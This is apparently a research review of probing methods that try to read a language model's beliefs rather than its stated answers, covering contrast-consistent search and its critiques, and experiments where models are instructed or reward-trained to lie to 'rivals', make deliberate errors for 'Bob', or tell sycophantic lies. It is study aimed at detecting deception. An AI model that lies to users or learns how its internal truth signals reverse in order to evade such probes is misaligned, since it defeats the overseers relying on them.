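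CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and turns each one into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The researcher runs both through the model and stores their activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then fits a linear probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, by minimising this loss over n questions:

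$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\right)$$

Here x⁺ is the text that answers "Yes" and x⁻ is the text that answers "No". The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would also minimize this term, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

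For example, if the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 in the first case. The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the answer key and kept the more accurate one, although they describe a way that could in principle settle this without labels.

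"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. The averages exclude one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels averaged 83.7%.

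To see whether CCS was just recovering the models' answers, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. This hardly affected most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8% with activations from the encoder, which reads the question, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from the decoder, which writes the answer.

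This is some evidence that CCS can find something other than the answer, and that it depends more on the answer when it reads layers closer to the output. It isn't a test of lying. Burns and colleagues note that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false examples, may have made the model's answers worse. They say that they didn't test deliberate deception, and that the method might need changes to make sure it recovers the truth rather than what the model says.

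### Are there only a few features like truth?

CCS relies on the claim that few features in a language model are as consistent as truth. Burns developed this into a plan for superhuman models in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* (2022). Such a model might represent both what it believes and what a human would say, and both would be consistent. If only a few features are this consistent, a researcher could find them all and work out what each one represents.

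One way to distinguish what a human would say from what the model believes is to use questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The feature for what a human would say should then be close to 50%, while the model's belief should be close to 0 or 100%. This wouldn't work on questions that people confidently get wrong, so the researcher would have to pick ones on which people have no opinion.

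The test is a reasonable answer to ARC's problem, at least for ordinary cases, but it doesn't help much with answer-reading probes. It separates a well-informed model from less informed people, and the model is just as well informed when it answers a question. Its upcoming answer to a very hard question will be as confident as its belief if it is willing to tell people what it knows, and may be equally confident in the other direction if it lies.

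Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research rejected the claim about consistency itself in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. Let h(q) be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and take the probe

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

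The two probabilities add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The property could be whether the question has an even number of letters, or whether the model is about to answer "Yes".

The proof shows that such a probe exists in principle, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the choice among these probes then depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. So they tested prompts that contain a prominent feature unrelated to the question.

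"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. When either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews dropped to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

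In the next experiment, the prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, followed by a randomly chosen opinion of it from Alice, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the CCS probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" was the same in Alice's opinion and at the end of the text, rather than what Alice believed. That feature also satisfies the loss, because if Alice thinks the review is positive, the text ending in "positive" matches and the one ending in "negative" doesn't. The probes could also have read the model's expected answer. In a prompt that says everyone copies Alice, the most likely continuation of "I think it is"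 is probably whatever Alice said. Her opinion, the word match and the expected answer would then agree on every prompt, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the probes read.

A subtler version left out Alice's opinion of the text in question. Instead, it included examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate, so these methods don't always find a character's opinion instead of the correct answer.

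Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that there are only a few candidates. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be roughly consistent. How many such features a model contains is an empirical question that these experiments don't answer, but they do show that consistency alone isn't enough to identify the right one.

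The results of Burns and colleagues also support this. They tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between the two texts in each pair vary most. PCA doesn't use the consistency loss, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy, only about one point less than CCS. This suggests that most of the accuracy comes from building the contrast pairs and removing the effect of "Yes" and "No". As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, removing that effect leaves whichever feature is the next most prominent, which need not be knowledge.

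### Prominent features in more realistic data

Random words at the end of film reviews are an artificial distraction. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for distractions that could arise in practice. Their study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research programme MATS. They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a researcher trains a probe on labelled easy examples and applies it to harder ones. Their easy examples were Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements. Easy-to-hard generalisation is close to ARC's original plan of training a reporter on the cases people understand.

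The methods worked well on unmodified grade-school maths problems. Canavan and colleagues then added features unrelated to whether a solution was correct, including sycophancy, punctuation and verb tense. Performance fell most for the most prominent features.

The drops were larger with features that were already in the data. In a collection of political claims, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the claims were true. In a collection of online comments, most methods picked up toxicity even when the prompt asked about something else. Combining several PCA directions into an ensemble avoided the error on the political claims but not on the comments. The accompanying paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that very prominent features other than truth caused trouble for every prompting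 and probing method in the study.

One of the prompting methods uses a model's own answers as labels. The model labels some examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels in the prompt, repeating this several times. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the repetition made the labels consistent, but the method ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. The researchers had wanted scores in the middle for political opinions, since these have no agreed right answer.

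A method can also fail because the model doesn't treat the desired concept as relevant. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method in which a model produces its own training labels by looking for a coherent set. In one test, the model had to label which of two poems was better. The researchers counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun", but didn't tell the model. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't single out poems that mention the sun.

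If a model's upcoming answer is more prominent than a belief it doesn't express in the same way, an unsupervised method could miss the belief. Canavan and colleagues didn't study models that try to interfere with the methods. They warn that people would mainly use unsupervised methods where no correct labels exist, so nobody would notice if a method had found the wrong feature.

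## What does a probe trained on truthful answers report when the model answers falsely?

Researchers can check whether a probe tracks the truth or the upcoming answer by training it where a model answers truthfully and applying it where the same model answers falsely. Two studies that did this seem to disagree. Mallen and colleagues found that most such probes still identified the correct answer, while in Jayabahu's experiments some probes ranked almost every pair of test items in the wrong order. Much of the difference arises because one study reports results from the earliest layer that works well and the other from the last layer. How consistently the models answered falsely also matters. Both studies grade their probes against the correct answer, which is a good stand-in for the model's belief only where the model knows that answer.

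### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of two-choice questions, using a separate copy for each combination of model and question set. Each of the resulting 96 "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob.

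Bob's mistakes follow a rule. In the addition task, the prompt gives a sum such as "23 + 45 = 68" and a name, and the model replies True or False. It should accept only the correct result when the name is Alice, and only a result whose first digit is one too high when the name is Bob, so for Bob it should reject 68 and accept 78. In another task, Bob thinks a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city, which is often correct. The researchers didn't reverse every correct answer because they wanted Bob's errors to be plausible.

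They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output agree, and applied them to Bob's, where the two can differ.

In their hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number for sums and on population for cities. This imitates the situation in the ARC report, where people can check only the easy answers.

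### How much of the gap the probes recover

Because Bob is often right, a probe that only predicts his answers can have a respectable AUROC for the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore measure how far a probe gets from Bob's level of accuracy to Alice's:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here A is the AUROC of the transferred probe. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from last-layer activations on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the correct answers from last-layer activations on Alice's prompts. All three are scored against the correct answers.

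When trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.89, reaching about 0.85. On the easy-to-hard test, the best probe scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 75% of that gap, calculated from unrounded scores.

The floor varies widely around its average from task to task. On the first of these tests, it was 0.92 for science questions, where Bob's answers are nearly always a good guide to the truth, and 0.21 for multiplication, where they are usually misleading. The best method recovered 90% of the gap on multiplication, so its success doesn't depend on tasks where Bob is right.

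The measure is unreliable when the floor and the ceiling are close. On hard questions about capitals, they were 0.89 and 0.93, and the same method scored −103% because a small shortfall in AUROC is large compared with a gap of 0.04. The researchers therefore averaged the AUROCs before computing the overall percentages.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, like those in Contrast-Consistent Search. This probe reads a position where the researchers have already supplied an answer, so the model isn't about to give its own. Ordinary logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, recovered 81% and 68% in the two tests. Those figures are fairer to compare with Jayabahu's, which come from the same position.

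### Middle and late layers

All of these results come from the earliest informative layer, the first one whose probe does nearly as well on held-out Alice questions as the best layer's probe. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in later layers were less predictable on Bob's prompts and sometimes matched the model's output. Good performance on Alice's questions did little to predict this.

Even when a late-layer probe followed Bob's answers, another linear probe could decode the correct answers from the same activations. When the researchers trained a new last-layer probe on Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels, its AUROC on hard questions was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

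The researchers proposed their rule for choosing a layer partly because middle layers had transferred better in these same models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) gave the rule a more independent test. They used it to choose layers when they repeated the experiment on a transformer with 3 billion parameters and on Mamba, a recurrent network that carries information forward in a compressed memory instead of looking back at every earlier token.

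Difference-of-means probes trained on Alice's easy questions had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Bob's hard questions in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer. Some tasks provide little evidence for those averages. On capitals, for example, Mamba's own answers for Bob had an AUROC of 0.91, the same as for Alice. Addition is more informative because the model's answers for Bob had an AUROC of 0.31, while the probe reached 0.73. On modular addition and squaring, the probe did no better than chance.

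Contrast-Consistent Search rarely followed Bob's output in the original study, even in late layers. It was also less accurate, recovering 54% of the gap on the easy-to-hard test. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, it recovered only 15%. This is disappointing because the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can train on questions nobody can label.

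### The secret-bit game

Jayabahu's game uses much simpler facts. The system prompt states, for example, that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for the flag's value and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model should reply K to an ally and L to a rival. The letters and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning to predict a particular letter.

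Some models were instructed to lie to rivals. Others were trained to do so by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth, a reward of 1.5 for telling a rival a falsehood, and penalties for the opposite. One of the trained models, Gemma-2-9B, gave rivals the wrong value on every evaluated trial and gave allies the right one at least 99.8% of the time.

Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials only and another on ally and rival trials together. Both used the true bit as the label, and both took activations from the last token of the prompt. Here are their AUROCs for the true bit on new rival trials, at the final layer:

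| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
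| Mistral-7B, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The figures for the first Gemma model are averages over three training runs. An AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit means an AUROC of 0.994 for its opposite, which is the answer the game prescribes for rivals. The mixed probe finds the true bit in the same activations without ranking errors, so the ally-only probe's low AUROC doesn't show that training taught the model to hide the truth.

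In four models trained by reward, the cosine similarity between the weights of the mixed probe and the ally-only probe was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, so the probes are different directions that share a component. The mixed probe isn't the ally-only probe with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would give wrong answers on ally trials.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the probes were trained on different amounts of data, about 700 examples for the mixed probe and about 350 for the ally-only probe. Half of the mixed probe's examples were rival trials labelled with the truth. More ally trials would not have made the two candidate labels differ, but without a comparison at equal size, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels and how much from the extra data. Jayabahu claims only that the true bit is still linearly readable.

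### Models that told every rival the same thing

The last two models in the table never learned to lie on demand. The Llama model told every rival that the bit was 1, and the Mistral model told every rival that it was 0. About half of these answers were false because the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Splitting the error rate by the true bit distinguishes this pattern from occasional lying, since the Llama model was right on every rival trial where the bit was 1 and wrong on every one where it was 0.

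Their ally-only probes did not reverse, which might suggest that these probes read the truth. The two-feature model from earlier shows why that doesn't follow. A probe trained on truthful answers gives an item the score 2(a²b + c²s), where b is now the secret bit, s is the answer, and a and c are the strengths of the two features. Take a = 1 and c = 2, so that the answer dominates:

| | Bit is 1 | Bit is 0 |
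|---|---|---|
| The model lies to rivals | −6 | +6 |
| The model always tells rivals 1 | +10 | +6 |

The same probe has an AUROC of 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A constant answer adds the same amount to every rival's score, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The bit therefore determines the ranking, even though the answer has four times the weight.

The study leaves open whether a reversed probe follows the prescribed answer or the answer the model gives, because the two are the same in a model that always lies as intended. The constant-answer models offer weak evidence against the first possibility. Their prescribed answer is still the opposite of the bit, so a probe that followed it should have reversed, and these did not. The evidence is weak because a model that never learned the game may not represent the prescribed answer at all. A better test would score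 a single probe against both answers on trials where the model makes a mistake, but Jayabahu doesn't report that comparison.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or models can either train a new probe for each one or use a frozen probe, which is fitted once and applied to all of them. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 instructions about lying to rivals. The mildest was to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strictest was to lie on every rival request without exception. The model's weights were the same throughout. This version of the game had no letter codes.

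Probes refitted on each instruction's ally trials had final-layer AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A frozen probe, fitted under one standard instruction and applied to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under the strictest instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

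Two probes can agree on ally trials and disagree on rival trials if they weight the bit and the answer differently. Suppose the bit and the answer are each coded as +1 for a value of 1 and −1 for a value of 0. The first probe weights the bit by 3 and the answer by 1, and the second reverses these weights. When the bit is 1 and the model truthfully tells an ally 1, both probes give a score of 4. When the bit is 1 but the model tells a rival 0, the first probe gives 2 and the second gives −2.

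The refitted probes alone don't show that the strictest instruction reversed how the model represents the bit, because the probe changed along with the prompt. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the gap in the probes' scores either. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe doesn't necessarily measure better, since the activations may change in a way that makes the probe unsuitable. If it fails, only a refitted probe can show whether the information is still there. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both.

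### When the model has to work out the bit

The most serious limit of the main experiment is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe could be reading a copy of that token that the model kept, whether or not the model uses it. In that experiment's models, a mixed probe could read the bit by layer 4, which is about what we would expect if it were reading a copy.

Jayabahu also tested a version where the model has to infer the bit. One prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than" or swap the quantities, so the bit depends on both which queue is longer and whether the rule says "more than" or "fewer than". Neither fact predicts the bit by itself, and a weighted sum of the two can't compute it.

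In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes could read both of these facts perfectly at layers 8 and 16, but a mixed probe for the bit was still at chance. The mixed probe had reached 1.000 by layer 24. This pattern suggests that the network had combined the two facts by then, and makes copying from the prompt an unlikely explanation. A probe trained on two of the four question templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

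The ally-only probes reversed less strongly in this version, falling to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in an instructed Qwen2.5-14B. These models were also much worse at the game. Gemma lied on 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on 73.3% of theirs, while Qwen's rates were 63.9% and 86.3%. Three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie about an inferred bit failed, so the study has no model that reliably lied about a fact it had to infer.

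Jayabahu applied a frozen mixed probe, trained on both honest answers and lies in the original game, to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Even with mixed training, the probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over from values stated in the prompt to values that follow from the prompt.

### What happens when researchers push on these directions

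A bit that a probe can read may have no effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, Jayabahu steered the model by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to its activations, then observed how its answers changed.

The instructed Gemma told rivals the truth on 41.9% of trials when the bit was 1. Pushing its layer 32 activations backwards or forwards along the ally-only direction moved this rate to between 16.1% and 92.9%. Pushing along the mixed direction moved it only to between 36.5% and 52.4%. In the reward-trained Gemma, pushing along the mixed direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the push was 1.35 times the typical length of an activation vector.

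The direction that tracks the truth better therefore has less influence on the model's answers. This makes sense if the ally-only direction contains a large answer component. At layers 8 and 16, where the two directions were nearly identical, steering with them also had similar effects. At layer 40, steering with either direction had little effect, perhaps because the model's answer was already determined by then.

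These experiments can't establish whether the model uses the bit. Jayabahu applied the same push on every trial, so a push towards "the bit is 1" and a push towards "answer 1" would have similar effects. Removing the mixed direction from the activations didn't change the model's behaviour, but it also didn't remove the bit, which a new probe could still recover with an AUROC of 1.000.

Mallen and colleagues also intervened on their quirky models by reflecting activations across the plane perpendicular to a probe's weights. Interventions with difference-of-means probes affected the output much more than those with logistic regression probes. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best.

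### Where in the network the reading reverses

The choice of layer explains much of the apparent conflict. In one training run of the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-only probe ranked rival trials mostly correctly until layer 26 of 42, where its score fell to 0.354. The score was 0.008 at the next layer and 0.000 from layer 29 to the end. In each model with reversed probes that Jayabahu plots, an ally-only probe scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. If the study had reported only those layers, it would have seemed to confirm the findings of Mallen and colleagues.

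Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, using system prompts that told it either to be honest or to lie. Under the most effective lying prompts, its accuracy fell below 5%. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, and labelled each example by whether the statement was true.

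In the early and middle layers, some probes trained under the honest prompt were up to 90% accurate under the lying prompt. After about layer 23 of 80, the accuracy of many probes fell sharply, to as low as 10%. Campbell and colleagues also trained probes under the lying prompt with the same truth labels. The weights of the two sets of probes pointed in similar directions before layer 23 and in opposite directions afterwards.

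The two-feature model explains why these two changes happen together. Under the honest prompt, the difference of means gives a direction proportional to au + cv. Under the lying prompt the answer is always the opposite of the truth, so it gives au − cv. The cosine similarity between them is

$$\frac{a^2 - c^2}{a^2 + c^2}$$

This value is close to 1 when the truth is much stronger than the answer, and close to −1 when the answer is much stronger. A transferred probe's score on a lie is proportional to a² − c², so it has the same sign. The weights should therefore start to point in opposing directions at the same depth where the transferred probe's score changes sign.

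Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first works out whether the statement is true and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23. Besides using probes, they copied the attention heads' activations from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time. Replacing the activations in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Replacing them in only 46 selected heads in those layers raised it to 83%.

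The reversal came less than a third of the way through this network, but more than halfway through Gemma, so "use the middle layer" would have worked in Gemma and failed here. The earliest-informative-layer rule adapts to the model, but the first layer where truth is easy to read under honest prompts may already be past the reversal.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) instructed models to be truthful, neutral or deceptive. They trained probes on activations from just before the model's reply to predict the True or False it had been told to output. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Under the deceptive instruction, the accuracy of one type of probe on the Llama model rose from close to chance in the first eight layers to 79% at layer 14.

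So the instructed output can be decoded about halfway through these networks. But under the deceptive instruction, the instructed output is always the opposite of the truth. A probe that predicts one also predicts the other if its sign is reversed, so we can't tell from its accuracy which of them the model represents at that layer.

Long and colleagues argue that the factual information survives because a single boundary predicts the instructed output under all three instructions. They argue that later layers then select the opposite word. Their methods don't support a single boundary, because they trained separate probes for each instruction. To test for one, they would have to train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. They acknowledge that their probes can't establish how the later layers produce the lie.

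They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the features active under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16. The deceptive instruction has changed the activations by then, but some of those features may represent the instruction to deceive rather than the truth of the statement.

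Another problem is that models don't always lie when told to. When instructed to be deceptive, the Llama model still gave the correct answer on 10% of simple statements and 54% of "either … or" statements, and Mistral-7B did so on 92% of simple statements. For models like these, the instruction doesn't reliably predict the output.

### How consistently the model lies

A last-layer probe doesn't always reverse when the model lies. Jayabahu followed three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B as it learned to lie to rivals. In all three, the final-layer ally-only probe still had an AUROC of 1.000 when the model was lying on up to 90% of rival trials, but the AUROC later fell sharply. In one run, it dropped from 0.828 when the model lied on 95.9% of trials to 0.372 at 96.4%, and soon reached zero. Probes on middle layers could read the bit throughout.

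In models that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, no probe trained only on ally trials scored above 0.056 at the final layer. The lying rate alone doesn't predict a reversal. The instructed Gemma lied on only 79.7% of rival trials, and its probe fell to 0.015. An instructed Mistral lied to every rival, and its probe stayed at 0.970. But that model also gave allies the wrong answer nearly half the time, so its answers didn't reliably match the truth in the ally trials used to train the probe.

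Jayabahu compared eight pairs of models from families other than Llama, all perfectly honest with allies and perfectly deceptive toward rivals, and every probe scored 0.000 however the model had come to lie. An earlier comparison of Llama models had seemed to suggest that reinforcement learning taught a model to conceal the truth, because the probe scored 0.000 on a model trained by reward and at least 0.985 on one instructed to lie. But the instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of training.

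The quirky models probably separated their two modes less cleanly. Mallen and colleagues note that some may not have fully learned to distinguish Alice's prompts from Bob's. The researchers mostly used a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little. On the easy-to-hard test, their best method recovered 76% of the gap in models trained this way (excluding the largest), compared with 69% after full fine-tuning. This is consistent with more thorough training making transfer harder, but the difference is modest and the two kinds of training differ in other ways. Neither study varied both the layer and the consistency of lying across both tasks, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference between their results.

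### What the labels allow

The two studies also differ in what counts as a false answer, so the same fault in a probe would look like a total reversal in one and guessing in the other. In the secret-bit game, a rival should always get the opposite of the truth, so a probe that reads the answer perfectly has an AUROC of 0 for the truth. Bob follows his own rule and is often right, so a probe that predicts his answers has an average AUROC of 0.53 for the truth.

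Scoring doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Mallen and colleagues also measured how often probes agreed with Alice rather than Bob, using only questions where the two should disagree. At the chosen layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts still agreed mainly with Alice.

Both studies trained a probe on contexts with false answers, using the correct answers as labels, and found that it recovered the truth from the last layer almost as well as the model's performance would allow.

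Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found something similar with a wider range of statements. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them.

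The sycophantic lies came from asking the model a science question twice, the second time with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. A switch to the user's answer counted as a lie. Some of these switches may have been changes of mind, since it is reasonable to defer to a mathematician about mathematics. This could help explain why probes trained on ordinary facts failed to detect these lies.

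The failure was worse in chat models. Probes trained on factual and other non-ethical statements reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced its performance. As in the secret-bit game, the direction that worked in more contexts was less useful for steering the output.

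Training on both kinds of context requires labelled lies, which researchers don't have for a model that nobody has caught lying. A common substitute is to instruct a model to be honest or dishonest and label each example by the instruction. Jayabahu works out how often that label agrees with whether the model lied, on trials where the dishonest instruction calls for a lie:

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{dishonest}}\right]$$

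Each model was told to be honest in half the trials and dishonest in the other half. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to be dishonest, so the label for the instruction agreed with the label for the answer 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B obeyed every instruction, so its labels always agreed. A probe trained on Gemma's examples could therefore be detecting either the instruction or the lie, and the training data couldn't be used to tell which.

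Models sometimes answer truthfully when told to lie, so a probe can be tested on whether it detects the lie or only the instruction. Jayabahu trained probes on several wordings of the instructions and tested whether they scored lies above these truthful answers on a wording left out of training. Only two of the five wordings produced enough lies and truthful answers for the test. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. The probes were often very good at detecting an instruction to lie, but whether they gave higher scores to actual lies depended on the wording.

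## When a model endorses its own wrong answer, which does the probe follow?

So far the false answers have come from models instructed or trained to give them. Models also make ordinary mistakes, and often endorse them afterwards. A probe trained to recognise correct answers should give these mistakes a low score. Lu tested four models and found that the probes tended to give higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to correct answers it rejected. This is evidence that the probes don't track the truth. But a model that believes its mistake would endorse it too, so the result doesn't show whether the probes follow the model's belief or its self-report.

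### Four groups of answers

An answer can be right or wrong, and the model can say Yes or No when Lu later asks whether it believes the answer is correct. This gives four groups. For the question "What is 14 × 14?", they look like this:

| Group | Answer | Later judgement | Probe that reads correctness | Probe that reads the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and endorsed | 196 | Yes | High | High |
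| Correct but rejected | 196 | No | High | Low |
| Wrong but endorsed | 197 | Yes | Low | High |
| Wrong and rejected | 197 | No | Low | Low |

The model's judgement differs from the truth only when it rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one. Lu therefore tests how often a probe scores a wrong but endorsed answer above a correct but rejected one. The rate would be 100% for a probe that perfectly tracks the model's judgement and 0% for one that perfectly tracks correctness.

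### Three directions from four averages

Let μ be the average activation of a group, with C or W for correct or wrong and E or R for endorsed or rejected. Lu computes three directions from these averages:

$$\text{mixed} = \mu_{CE} - \mu_{WR}$$

$$\text{judgement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{CE} - \mu_{CR}) + (\mu_{WE} - \mu_{WR})\right]$$

$$\text{correctness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{CE} - \mu_{WE}) + (\mu_{CR} - \mu_{WR})\right]$$

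The judgement direction compares answers the model endorsed with answers it rejected, where both are correct or both are wrong. The correctness direction compares correct answers with wrong ones that the model judged the same way. The mixed direction compares correct answers the model endorsed with wrong answers it rejected, and is exactly the sum of the other two.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. Being correct adds 1 to the first number and being wrong subtracts 1, while a Yes adds 2 to the second number and a No subtracts 2. The mixed direction is then (2, 4), the judgement direction (0, 4) and the correctness direction (2, 0). They give these scores:

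| Group | Activation | Mixed | Judgement | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct but rejected | (1, −2) | −6 | −8 | 2 |
| Wrong but endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Wrong and rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 | −8 | −2 |

The mixed direction ranks the wrong answer that the model endorses above the correct answer that it rejects, because the model's judgement affects the activations more than correctness does, as in the earlier two-feature model. The correctness direction ranks the correct answer higher.

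### The experiment

Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 5,549 maths problems and 17,856 film questions. The maths problems have numerical answers and usually take several steps, while the film questions ask who played a given character and rely on recall. Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness. If a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and had the model judge them separately. Lu kept the pair only if both judgements passed the confidence cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7.

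Lu fitted the directions on one kind of question, applied them unchanged to the other, and averaged the results over the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

Lu also fitted a difference-of-means probe for correctness that ignores the judgements altogether. The table shows AUROCs on the disagreement cases:

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness-only probe, scored on judgement | Judgement direction, scored on judgement | Correctness direction, scored on correctness |
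|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
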